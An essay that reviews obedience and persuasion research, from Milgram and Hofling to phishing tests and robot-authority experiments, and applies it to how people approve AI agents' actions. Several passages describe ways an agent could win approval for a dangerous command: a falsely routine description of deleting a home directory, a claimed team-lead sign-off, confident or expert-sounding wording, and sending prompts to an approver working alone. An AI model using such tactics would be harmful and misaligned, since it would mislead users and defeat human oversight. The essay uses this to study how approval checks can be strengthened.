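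People heard the fourth prod only after resisting the other three, so they may have been about to stop anyway. But Alexander Haslam and colleagues cite another study that gave different prods to different participants, and the order worked worst there too. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority can work as a command, and that the fourth prod failed because it broke an earlier promise that participants could leave. Both points are plausible, but they also weaken the theory, because people who hold the experimenter to his promises are still exercising judgment. Participants were also listening to the learner, since they were most likely to stop at his strongest protests, notably the one at 150 volts.

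If approvers enter an agentic state, making refusal easy should not help much, because they have trouble seeing the decision as theirs. We would expect more compliance errors when a prompt says that someone else has taken responsibility, and fewer when the approver has to answer for the outcome. The explanation fits awkwardly here because the AI agent formally works for the approver. It applies more naturally to an employee whose company has told staff not to hold up the agents.

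### Commitment to the work

Haslam and Reicher propose that participants were engaged followers, who continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific project, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. On this view, the experimenter treats participants as partners when he makes requests or gives reasons ("The experiment requires that you continue"), and undermines that partnership when he gives an order without a reason.

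In the restaging with actors, participants who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to give stronger shocks (r = 0.56). The maximum shock correlated more strongly with identification with the learner (r = −0.59) than with identification with the experimenter (r = 0.36, not statistically significant). These figures are imprecise because there were only 14 actors, seven in one condition and one or two in each of the other four. The actors also rated their identification after the performance, so they could have adjusted their ratings to match what they had done.

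Grzyb and Dolinski raise two further problems. In an earlier study by Reicher and Haslam's group, experts judged that participants in the heart-trouble version would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet that version produced one of the highest rates of obedience. In another recent experiment by Grzyb, Dolinski and others, obedience was just as high when the researchers described the study as a commercial marketing test. It is hard to see why people would identify with marketing research as strongly as with science.

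In *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (2026), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed the original recordings of 136 sessions from four conditions close to the baseline. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they examined how well participants had followed the rules of the supposed memory test. For each wrong answer, a teacher had to complete five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer.

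None of the participants who went to 450 volts followed these steps all the way through. They broke the rules in 48.4% of their sequences, though they always pressed the switch. Participants who eventually refused broke the rules in 30.6% of their sequences before they stopped giving shocks. The most common violation among obedient participants was reading the next question while the learner was still shouting. The learner could not have heard it, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock. According to Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences with a protest, and disobedient ones in 9.4%.

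Violations became much more common as the learner's protests grew, and people who quit early missed the worst of them, which would lower their average rate. But Robbins also reports that at every point where the learner protested, obedient participants read over him more often, so the difference between the two groups probably isn't just due to how long people stayed.

If participants gave shocks because they believed in the science, as the committed followership account holds, they should have wanted the memory test to work. The tapes suggest that many obedient participants had stopped caring about the test or were too upset to carry it out properly. Neither possibility fits the account well, though distress fits better than indifference, because people can believe in a project and still do it badly under stress. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue instead that the experimenter's silence when participants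 broke the rules let the scientific setting break down, and that this worked as a form of coercion. The recordings cannot show which explanation is right because they capture what people said and did, but not why.

The tapes also make the contrast between Milgram's teachers and approvers less clear. Announcing each voltage was supposed to keep teachers aware of the escalation, but those who went furthest skipped the announcement more often than those who refused. Some may have been avoiding thinking about what they were doing. An approver could similarly notice something alarming early in a session, defer to the agent anyway, and then stop reading the commands closely. The later errors would look like inattention even though they began with deference. The software would not normally prevent this, because it accepts an approval whether or not the approver has read the command carefully.

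If people obey because they are committed to the work, a one-click refusal would change little, because committed approvers do not want to refuse. We would expect developers who care most about finishing the task to make the most errors. A prompt that gives a reason connected to their goal should persuade them better than one that insists, and an agent that wrote "You must approve this" would probably put them off.

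### Refusing to someone's face

A simpler explanation is that refusing was embarrassing. To stop, a teacher had to tell the experimenter to his face that the experiment was wrong, and Milgram observed that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". Grzyb and Dolinski describe a 2024 analysis by R. Künstler, who sorted Milgram's conditions by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. An average of 54.61% of participants continued to the last shock in the conditions that required a clash, compared with 11.25% in those that did not.

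Obedience fell to 22.5% when the experimenter was out of the room. In another condition, three teachers, the participant and two accomplices, each proposed a shock level, and the lowest was used. The accomplices always proposed an increase, but the participant could keep the shocks mild without arguing by naming a low number. Only 7 of 40 participants (17.5%) reached 450 volts.

Fear of confrontation cannot be the whole explanation. The obedience rate halved when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand, although the experimenter was no easier to defy, and it rose to 92.5% when someone else operated the switches. Künstler also sorted the conditions after the results were known, and in some of those that avoided a confrontation, the experimenter had not told participants to increase the shocks. The experimenter's directiveness was the strongest factor in the synthesis, so it may account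 for part of the gap.

This explanation gives the clearest prediction for approval prompts. Clicking "no" offends nobody and needs no explanation, so if embarrassment kept Milgram's teachers going, approvers should find it easy to refuse an action that worries them. Yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command with nobody in front of them to offend. Fear of confrontation therefore had little to do with those approvals, unless the testers felt awkward about interrupting software, which seems unlikely. The fear could matter when another person is involved, for instance if a manager is waiting for the result and will ask who stopped the agent.

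### Small steps and little time

Milgram's shocks rose gradually, so someone who had just given 135 volts had no obvious reason to refuse 150, and refusing would partly admit that the earlier shocks were wrong too. Russell connects this with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people agree more readily to a large request after agreeing to a small one. Russell also counts the gradual steps, the prods and the $4.50 payment among the "binding factors" that Milgram built into the procedure to keep people going.

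An agent's requests can escalate in a similar way, from reading a file to editing it, then to deleting a folder. If small steps are the main cause of obedience, approvers would let a dangerous action through more often at the end of such a series than when it appears on its own. One-click refusal would be of limited help, because the hard part is deciding which request to refuse.

Milgram's conditions did not vary the size of the steps separately, so it is not among the 14 factors in the synthesis. The points at which people refused to continue are some evidence against a purely gradual process. People were especially likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner demanded to be let out, although that step was no bigger than any other. This suggests that a clear change in what is at stake can interrupt gradual escalation. Small steps cannot explain the early errors in Anthropic's trial,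 where the dangerous command came without any build-up, but they might explain other errors in real projects.

Burger argued in 2014 that Milgram's teachers also had little time to reflect. They arrived expecting a memory test, found themselves punishing a stranger, and had to keep up with a steady run of questions and answers. None of the conditions in the synthesis isolated this factor either, so it remains plausible but largely untested by Milgram's data. Approval prompts usually wait for an answer, which should help a person who wants to think. But pressing a button is quicker than arguing with an experimenter, and a person can do it before any doubt has formed. If lack of reflection was the main problem in Milgram's laboratory, a one-click choice could make it worse, because it speeds up approval as much as refusal.

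### Doubts about the shocks

All these explanations depend on participants believing that they were hurting someone. In 1968 the psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that most of them probably did not believe this. Participants could reasonably conclude that everything was under control, whatever they heard through the wall, because a respectable university was unlikely to let a volunteer be electrocuted. One obedient participant said that the experimenters would not cause themselves trouble "by actually giving serious physical damage to a body".

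*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) revived the argument with an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which related people's belief in the shocks to how far they went. Perry told PsyPost (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, 2019) that obedience rested on "commonsense judgements" by people who found the scenario convincing to varying degrees. This is also supported by 91 interviews recorded straight after the sessions, 46 with obedient participants and 45 with people who had refused. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to them, and The Psychologist reported that most showed scepticism that the learner had come to serious harm.

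But there is good evidence that many participants believed the shocks were real. In answers that Milgram collected later, 80.1% said they had fully or probably believed it. In *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (Scientific American), Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris report from their reanalysis of Milgram's data that obedient and disobedient participants expressed very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would sweat and tremble over shocks they knew to be fake. In the Polish experiment of 2025, no participants said afterwards that they had doubted the shocks, and most still pressed every switch they were asked to press.

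Some of this conflict may come from confusing doubt that the shocks were real and painful with doubt that they would do lasting damage. A person can believe that the shocks are real and painful and still think that they will do no lasting damage, which is what the experimenter told anyone who asked. Obedient participants who said that the learner was not seriously harmed may have trusted that assurance, or they may have been making excuses afterward. If they trusted it, they were deferring to the experimenter about the facts. That differs from doing something they saw as wrong because he told them to, and it can happen without much inner conflict.

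It also has a close counterpart at an approval prompt. An approver may notice that a command looks destructive but assume that the tool would never offer anything dangerous, or that a backup or another safeguard will prevent harm. They then have no reason to click "no", however easy it is. If this is common, approvers should make fewer errors when the prompt makes clear that no safeguard will catch a mistaken approval, and removing social pressure should make little difference.

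Russell argues that disbelief excuses participants less than proponents of that explanation suppose. Because of the wall, participants could not be certain the shocks were fake, so those who suspected a trick and continued were risking someone else's safety. In the condition with friends and relatives, one man said he did not believe the learner was getting shocks. The experimenter replied that he might as well continue. "I can't take that chance," the man said, and stopped. If an approver is similarly unsure whether a command is harmful, stopping usually causes a short delay while someone checks it.

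## Orders and requests from an unseen authority at work

People sometimes obey an authority they can't see. In one hospital, a stranger on the telephone got more obedience than Milgram did in most of his conditions. Milgram's own results, however, suggest that an unseen requester, such as one whose request an approver reads on a screen, should have little power. His experimenter normally sat in the same room as the participant, and obedience fell to 22.5% when the experimenter left. Haslam and colleagues list the distance between participant and experimenter among the eight factors that reliably affected obedience.

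### A telephone order for an overdose

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published the hospital study in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of them knew. He had each nurse look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and then ordered 20 mg for a patient, Mr Jones. He claimed to be in a desperate hurry and said he would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

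The drug was a placebo. A hidden observer ended the trial when the nurse approached the patient with the drug or started to contact another professional, or after ten minutes.

The nurses had four reasons to refuse. They didn't know the caller, hospital rules did not allow them to give medication on telephone instructions, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum on the label. Still, 21 of the 22 started to comply, and only one questioned who Dr Smith was.

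This situation is closer to an approval prompt than anything in Milgram's laboratory. The nurse received one definite instruction, and the evidence against it was visible on the label, as the `~/` is visible in the deletion command. The doctor's promise to sign the form later resembles an agent's statement that the team lead has approved an action.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. So although the study is famous for demonstrating obedience, inattention seems to have caused roughly as many of the failures as deference did. The split is uncertain, because a nurse might have found it less embarrassing to say she had overlooked the label than to admit she had ignored it. Those who noticed the dose seem to have deferred more to the doctor's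 knowledge than to his right to give orders. None of this is good evidence for Milgram's agentic state, since nobody asked the nurses whether they felt responsible.

Dr Smith's title may also have contributed to the inattention, if nurses read a label less carefully when a doctor has already chosen the dose. Hofling's study cannot test this because no nurse heard the request from someone without a title.

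The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. The rule against telephone orders had probably stopped working as a warning, because nurses rarely followed it. A company policy that forbids certain commands could lose its effect in the same way on an approver whose colleagues routinely allow them. Software has no real equivalent of the doctors' annoyance, but a manager waiting for the agent to finish could become annoyed.

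Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other people, 12 graduate nurses and 21 student nurses, and 31 of them said they would refuse. These people worked or studied at a different hospital and had nobody waiting on the telephone, so the gap between the 6% who did not say they would refuse and the 95% who obeyed in the experiment exaggerates how badly people predict their own behaviour. It is still believable that people underestimate their own obedience. In 2025 Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults online to predict responses to Milgram's experiment. The participants expected much less obedience than Milgram found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them about Milgram's 65% result did not significantly change what they predicted for themselves. An approver's assurance that they would refuse a dangerous request is therefore weak evidence that they would.

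### When the nurses knew the drug

Eleven years after Hofling's study, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson reported a very different result in *Hospital nurses' compliance with medication overdose orders: a failure to replicate*. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real physician the nurses also knew, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two of them prepared to give the overdose.

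Both samples are small, but chance does not explain the gap in compliance. The true rate could plausibly be as low as about 77% in Hofling's study and as high as about 35% in Rank and Jacobson's.

Rank and Jacobson changed the drug, the caller and the access to colleagues all at once, so the two studies tested only two of the eight possible combinations of these changes. The familiar drug or the access to colleagues could account for the whole drop, or each might have had little effect without the other. The studies also took place in different hospitals about a decade apart, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors in that time.

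The help approvers need depends on which change mattered. If it was the familiar drug, Hofling's nurses mainly lacked the knowledge to recognise a dangerous order or the confidence to act on what they knew, and approvers would benefit most from a clear account of what a command does. If it was the chance to consult colleagues, approvers need somebody to ask. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, attributes the difference to discussing the order with others, but the experiment cannot establish that this was the cause.

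The physician's name is the least likely explanation for the lower compliance. Nurses had more reason to obey a real doctor they knew than an unknown Dr Smith, so this change should, if anything, have raised compliance. It might have lowered it if nurses felt freer to argue with someone they knew, or thought the order was out of character. Either way, nurses who could judge the drug and talk to each other were less likely to follow a bad order, even from a more credible authority.

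JoVE also cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, in which nurses who did not comply with an order felt more personally responsible than those who complied. The finding fits Milgram's theory better than Hofling's interviews do, but it is a correlation, and refusing an order may itself make people feel responsible.

Despite Rank and Jacobson's results, trained staff still sometimes follow bad orders. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues ran a simulated emergency with 48 paediatric resuscitation teams, in which an actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect order for a heart-rhythm drug. Half the teams followed it, even though they had colleagues beside them and were working within their own field. Teams followed the order more often when the actor behaved more hierarchically. But they were also handling an emergency with a senior physician in the room, so the study is weaker evidence about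 requests from a distance.

### Office keys and a call about spam

Making the same request with and without authority measures its effect more directly. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullee, Montoya and colleagues sent 31 "offenders" to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their office keys. Half of the offenders used authority to persuade the employee. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen half of the employees beforehand about this kind of manipulation.

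Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had. Authority had no significant effect, even though the requests were made face to face, where it should be strongest.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of authority large enough to matter. If about 59 employees met each kind of offender, the margin of error on the difference in compliance would be roughly 18 percentage points, and somewhat more because each offender visited several people. Authority could have raised compliance by ten points without the researchers detecting it. Still, it is clear that most unwarned people will give a stranger their keys, and that the stranger doesn't need a show of authority to get them.

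In another experiment by members of the same team, employees could not see the person making the request. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four offenders phone 48 employees and tell them that their computers were sending out spam. The callers said the employees could fix the problem by downloading and running a program from a website, which was untrusted. Among employees who had received no warning, 46.15% followed the instructions.

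These employees let unknown software run because someone who seemed to understand computers told them to. An approver makes almost the same decision, and most of the employees probably could not check whether their machine was sending spam. But the experiment compared warned with unwarned employees, so it does not show how many would have complied with a caller who seemed less expert.

In *Psychological manipulation*, an article for the British security research centre CREST, Bullée gives slightly different overall figures for the effect of the warnings. Among warned employees, 17% installed the software and 37% handed over keys, compared with 40% and 59% of the others. The improvement disappeared when more time passed between the warning and the attack.

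### Authority and urgency in phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or file, or into giving away information such as a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff, and these tests have produced far larger samples than the telephone experiments. People who write such emails often believe that appeals to authority work. The penetration tester Alec Auer, whom companies hire to attack them, says that lures based on obedience or urgency work better than those based on curiosity, though this is a professional impression and not a measurement. Auer's explanation in *The psychology of phishing* is that people "don't want to cause a fuss or delay" and will usually do what their boss asks.

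Research on authority cues in phishing is mixed. *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* lists several studies, including one by Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), as evidence that signs of authority, urgency or scarcity make phishing more successful. It also cites a 2020 experiment by De Bona and Paci in which urgency drew more responses than authority did.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 related companies during 2024. They wrote 31 templates and recorded whether each one was urgent or authoritative, along with the share of recipients who did something unsafe, such as clicking the link or submitting information. Weighting each template by the number of employee groups that received it gives these averages:

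| | Not urgent | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Not authoritative** | 1.3% (3 templates) | 5.9% (5 templates) |
| **Authoritative** | 5.4% (15 templates) | 4.2% (8 templates) |

Authoritative emails succeeded much more often than others when the emails were not urgent, but slightly less often when they were. Overall, authoritative emails succeeded 5.1% of the time and the others 4.7%. The 1.3% figure deserves little weight because it comes from only three templates: a Black Friday offer, a notice about Adobe software and a message reading "Can you assist me with this?" The templates also differed in much more than urgency and authority, and "authoritative" covered a delivery notice from DHL as well as messages from the human resources department. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of authority, but a large and general effect should have been easier to see.

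Looking like ordinary internal business seems to have mattered more. By the same calculation, emails that appeared to come from inside the company succeeded 6.3% of the time, and those from outside 3.9%. The most successful template, at 36.0%, imitated a notice from the work-tracking program Jira that somebody had mentioned the recipient in a task, although fewer than 100 people received it. Among the widely sent templates, "HR Personal Information Update" did best (10.8%), followed by "RE: Quick approval / Call follow-up" (10.6%). The researchers classed the second as urgent but not authoritative, so employees apparently responded to a request for quick approval without a senior person's name on it.

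Other large studies give reason to doubt that any one cue explains much. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Overall, 7.22% clicked, and preliminary results from a follow-up survey suggest no difference in clicking between types of cue. This comparison covers only broad types, so a single cue, such as a manager's name, could still have had an effect. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees and found that a rating of how hard each email was to recognise as phishing predicted their behaviour, whereas training had no significant effect.

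Evidence is mixed on whether training helps people resist such requests. Tóth and colleagues report that unsafe responses halved within six months under a programme that required employees to take a short course after each mistake. But every employee was in the programme, so there was no untrained comparison group, and the emails changed from month to month. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months, and conclude that training offered limited value. The randomised result deserves more weight. Together with the brief effect of Bullée's warnings, it suggests that an annual lesson about false authority would do little for approvers.

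Click rates of 5% or 7% are far below the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. Most of that gap probably exists because a phishing attack fails if the employee leaves the email unopened, while an approval prompt holds up the agent until somebody answers. A phone caller also expects a reply, and compliance was much higher in the experiments where people had to respond, at 46% for the call about spam and 95% for Hofling's order. Phishing emails are useful for comparing cues, but their click rates probably greatly underestimate how often people will approve an agent's actions.

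### Rank, secrecy and a deadline

Criminals who impersonate executives to obtain payments usually rely on more than rank. Suppose a finance employee receives an email from someone posing as the chief executive. The sender tells the employee to transfer a deposit for a confidential acquisition by five o'clock and to tell nobody, because a leak would ruin the deal.

Each part of the message disables a different check. The executive's rank gives the employee a reason to assume that somebody competent has approved the payment. The deadline leaves little time to look at the account details and makes a delay seem harmful. Secrecy stops the employee from asking a colleague, and also explains why the payment is bypassing the normal process, which should otherwise arouse suspicion. Calling the executive back on a known number would expose the fraud, but the employee may feel that this shows distrust.

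Dr Smith's call relied on rank and urgency. It did not demand secrecy, but it reached nurses on night duty, when there were probably few people to ask. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could talk to colleagues, and nearly all of them refused. If consultation protected them, secrecy may be the most dangerous part of the fraudster's message, and an approver should be especially wary of any request that discourages a second opinion. An agent with no intent to deceive can still isolate an approver by sending its prompt to one person who is working alone.

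### Why distance did not protect the nurses

When the experimenter in Milgram's laboratory was at a distance, he could not watch the teachers or argue with them, but they could still hear the learner protesting. Teachers who wanted to stop had a good reason to do so and nobody present to pressure them. Hofling's nurses heard no patient protest, and they thought a doctor was on his way to the ward, so refusing would have led to a confrontation within ten minutes.

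Distance also doesn't weaken the belief that a requester knows what he is doing. In a 1974 experiment, Leonard Bickman found that people obeyed a uniformed guard more than a civilian, whether or not the guard was watching them, and concluded that the guard's power came mainly from seeming legitimate. Similarly, about half of the nurses who complied in Hofling's study trusted a doctor's judgment about a dose, which they could do as easily over the telephone as in person.

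An approver's situation usually resembles that of the nurses in the hospital study, in that the people an action would harm are silent and the request arrives through the same channel as legitimate ones. In these conditions an unseen requester can get very high compliance, particularly from someone who cannot judge the request and has nobody to ask. It is much less certain how much of that compliance comes from the requester's rank, since Hofling never varied rank and Bullee and colleagues found no significant effect when they did. We expect a false "approved by the team lead" to cause some extra errors, but probably fewer than occur because a dangerous command looks like the fifty harmless ones before it.

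## Whether people defer to robots and confident AI

Hofling's nurses could defer to a doctor's right to give orders or to his knowledge of drugs. An AI agent has no obvious right to give orders, because it formally works for the approver, but it may well seem more knowledgeable. People could therefore go along with a machine because they feel obliged to or because they think it is probably right. Experiments in which a robot tells people to do something unpleasant mostly test whether they feel obliged to obey, while experiments in which a machine gives advice on a hard question test how readily people believe it.

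### A robot in the experimenter's place

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a robot give the orders in a shortened version of Milgram's procedure. Twenty people took instructions from the robot and another 20 from a professor. The session ended at the tenth switch, 150 volts, for ethical reasons. Science in Poland reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group (90%) pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and the ninth.

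The identical results are weaker evidence than they look. With 20 people per group, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Nearly everyone also reached the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear (a ceiling effect). In Milgram's first published experiment, all 40 men went past the tenth switch, at 150 volts, and 14 refused later, so a version that ended at that switch would have recorded perfect obedience. An earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter, covered in The Psychologist, also found 90% obedience at ten switches. This design could not detect whether people would stop obeying a robot sooner than a professor at 300 volts.

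Some participants may also have been obeying the university rather than the robot. Researchers had scripted everything the robot did, and the participants had signed up for a university study, so they could assume that scientists had approved the procedure. To test whether a robot has authority of its own, researchers would need to have it contradict the people who run the study, for instance by continuing after the professor has called a halt.

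Approvers are in a similar position, since a company stands behind the agent. A developer who thinks "Anthropic wouldn't let it do that" is trusting the vendor. The Polish experiment is decent evidence that people will obey a machine up to about 150 volts when an institution stands behind it, but it only weakly supports the idea that people see machines as authorities in their own right.

### Orders to do dull work

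People are less likely to obey a robot than a human when told to keep doing something boring. Cormier and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had people change the extensions of computer files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 files to as many as 5,000. When someone wanted to stop, the experimenter, either a human or a small humanoid robot, used prods modelled on Milgram's. With the human, 86% of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot.

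In 2016 Geiskkovitch and colleagues published results for two other machines in the same role. With a disc-shaped robot, 38% of participants stayed at the task, and with a computer server that had lights and sounds, 50% did. The groups were small, so these differences may be due to chance, but some participants apparently obeyed even when the machine didn't look human. This makes the findings a little more relevant to AI agents, which usually appear only as text.

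A more recent version found a smaller gap in the same direction as the earlier results. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, report that 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human. According to ScienceBlog, they assigned participants to the two supervisors at random. Distinguishing a 12-point gap from chance requires at least about 110 people in each group, more than most of these experiments recruit.

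People working under the robot were also slower and less effective. They may have felt less pressure to please it and done just enough to stay in the study. An approver can't comply half-heartedly, because even a reluctant click on "yes" runs the whole command.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Press ten shock switches | 90% | 90% |
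| Cormier and colleagues | Rename files for 80 minutes | 46% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Rename files | 63% | 75% |

Two other experiments show that the task affects whether people obey a machine as readily as a human. Haring and colleagues asked military cadets to search blurry radar images for hostile targets and urged them to continue when they wanted to stop. The cadets persisted for about 28 minutes with a human coach and for roughly 8 to 11 minutes with robots. But when Schneeberger and colleagues asked people to do increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse, an animated character on a screen was as effective as a human on a video call. About 45% of participants completed all 18 tasks.

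In most of these experiments, the machine had no special knowledge that could justify the order, and people can see without expertise that renaming 5,000 files by hand is pointless. The results are therefore evidence about obligation. People seem to feel less of it towards a machine than towards a person, but still enough that a third to two-thirds of them kept renaming files.

A robot outside the laboratory got a similar level of compliance. Agrawal and Williams's 2018 field study, *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, stationed a robot as a guard at a building exit, where it gave instructions with gestures and changes in its tone of voice. About 60% of people complied, although nobody had told them that the robot had any right to direct them. The figure can't be compared with Milgram's, because the study didn't also test a human guard and people give up very little by following a guard's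 instructions at a door.

The people who complied also saw the robot as less aggressive than those who refused did, which suggests they trusted it more than they feared it. But they may have judged it more kindly because they had already complied.

A commanding manner can reduce a robot's influence. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which a robot called Pepper helped 32 volunteers with simple tasks, such as recalling a sequence of items, and tried to change their answers. The robot acted as the experimenter for some volunteers and more like a peer for the others, with the researcher, Shane Saunderson, as the experimenter. Volunteers were more willing to follow the robot's suggestions when it acted as a peer.

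With only 32 participants, this result is tentative, but it resembles the failure of Milgram's fourth prod, which told participants they had no choice. People may wrongly approve more actions when an agent makes helpful suggestions than when it issues orders, and most commercial agents already sound like helpful colleagues.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and Clingo's *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) tested belief much more directly. In two experiments with 558 people in total, participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to say which it showed. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

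UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a study in which a robot gave random opinions on people's choices. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgment about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy fell from about 70% for first choices to about 50% for final choices.

Random advice lowers accuracy because most first choices are right, so it contradicts more right answers than wrong ones. Out of 100 first choices, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Random advice contradicts about half of each group, which is 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If people reverse two-thirds of the contradicted choices, they lose about 23 right answers and gain 10, which leaves 57 right. The reported fall is somewhat steeper, though all of these figures are rounded. People who followed the robot every time would score 50%, the same as chance.

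Interviews and survey answers afterwards indicated that the participants took the decisions seriously. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and had urged them to treat the simulation as real. This is evidence against blaming careless approvals entirely on low stakes, as one might with Anthropic's testers, although no one could actually be killed in the simulation.

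It is less clear that the participants were being unreasonable. They had seen the marked image only briefly and could not look at it again, and a second observer's opinion is useful if that observer is usually right. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be mistaken, but the participants did not know that its advice was random. Nobody told them whether their choices had been correct, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. They overestimated its reliability, but they were not obeying orders, because the robot only gave advice.

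Both experiments compared robots with other robots. Neither included a human adviser who also guessed at random, so we cannot tell whether people trusted the robot because it was a machine or would have given any second opinion the same weight.

Holbrook and colleagues found that people trusted a robot in the room no more than one on a screen, and trusted a more humanlike robot only modestly more. Physical presence may matter more for whether people follow orders. In 2011 Bainbridge and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow an odd instruction, such as throwing a book in the bin, when the robot was physically there than when they saw it on video. If so, a text-only agent would be less able than a robot in the room to get people to follow orders, but nearly as able to persuade them.

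Adults are harder to sway when they can see the answer for themselves. *Children conform, adults resist* used the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which people make an easy visual judgment after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. It reports that adults conformed to human peers but resisted a group of small humanoid robots, while children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots.

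These results suggest that approvers defer to an agent more when they are less able to judge the action themselves. For a developer who reads shell commands fluently, judging a deletion command is like making one of Asch's easy judgments. For someone who doesn't know what `~/` means, it is more like judging the image that has disappeared, and the agent's description is the best information available. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments differed in many other ways, but researchers could easily test it by giving the same misleading description to people with different levels of skill.

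An approval prompt keeps the command on the screen, so an approver can check it again, which should make errors less likely than in the drone task. But Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, whereas an approver normally sees the agent's proposal and description first. Some approvers may therefore never form an opinion of their own, which could make errors more likely.

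### Confident wording and fluent explanations

A language model's phrasing can change how reliable its answer seems. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

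Explanations can instead increase people's trust in a model's answers. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read them with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

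These experiments provide evidence about what people believe but hardly any about what they feel obliged to accept, since nobody has a duty to accept a search engine's answer about medicine. They also support Mitchell and colleagues' warning that a tired overseer may accept a rationale because it is fluent. An explanation is useful to an approver only if it makes a bad action look worse than a good one. For example, the explanation "Remove old test and planning folders" makes deleting a home directory look like routine tidying.

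Having agents express more doubt would help if they were less sure of the actions that turn out badly, but an agent that has misread its task may be fully confident. An agent that hedged every request would also give approvers another repeated phrase to ignore. The finding about sources and contradictions is more promising, because those features give people something they can check.

Kim and colleagues, and Steyvers and colleagues, varied doubt, length and supporting detail, but not claims to expertise. A prompt that includes the line "I have reviewed this as a security specialist" might be more persuasive than one that is only confident, or people might discount it because software can claim anything. The Toronto experiment gives a slight reason to expect people to discount it, although it varied the robot's role and not its expertise.

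### The trial nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have varied the confidence, urgency or claimed sign-off in an agent's approval prompt while keeping the action the same, so the size of any authority effect there is unknown. The figures of 46%, 63% and 90% from robot studies cannot be used to estimate it, because participants in those studies faced an experimenter who kept prodding them when they hesitated.

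A good trial would have to avoid the ceiling effect that limits the Polish experiment. About 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command without any added authority cue, so a claimed sign-off could raise that figure by 14 percentage points at most. Researchers would need more than 600 testers for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 86% to 91%. They could learn more by starting with conditions in which people usually refuse. Players of scalex.dev's game approved only about a third of the threats, which leaves plenty of room for an authority cue to raise that share.

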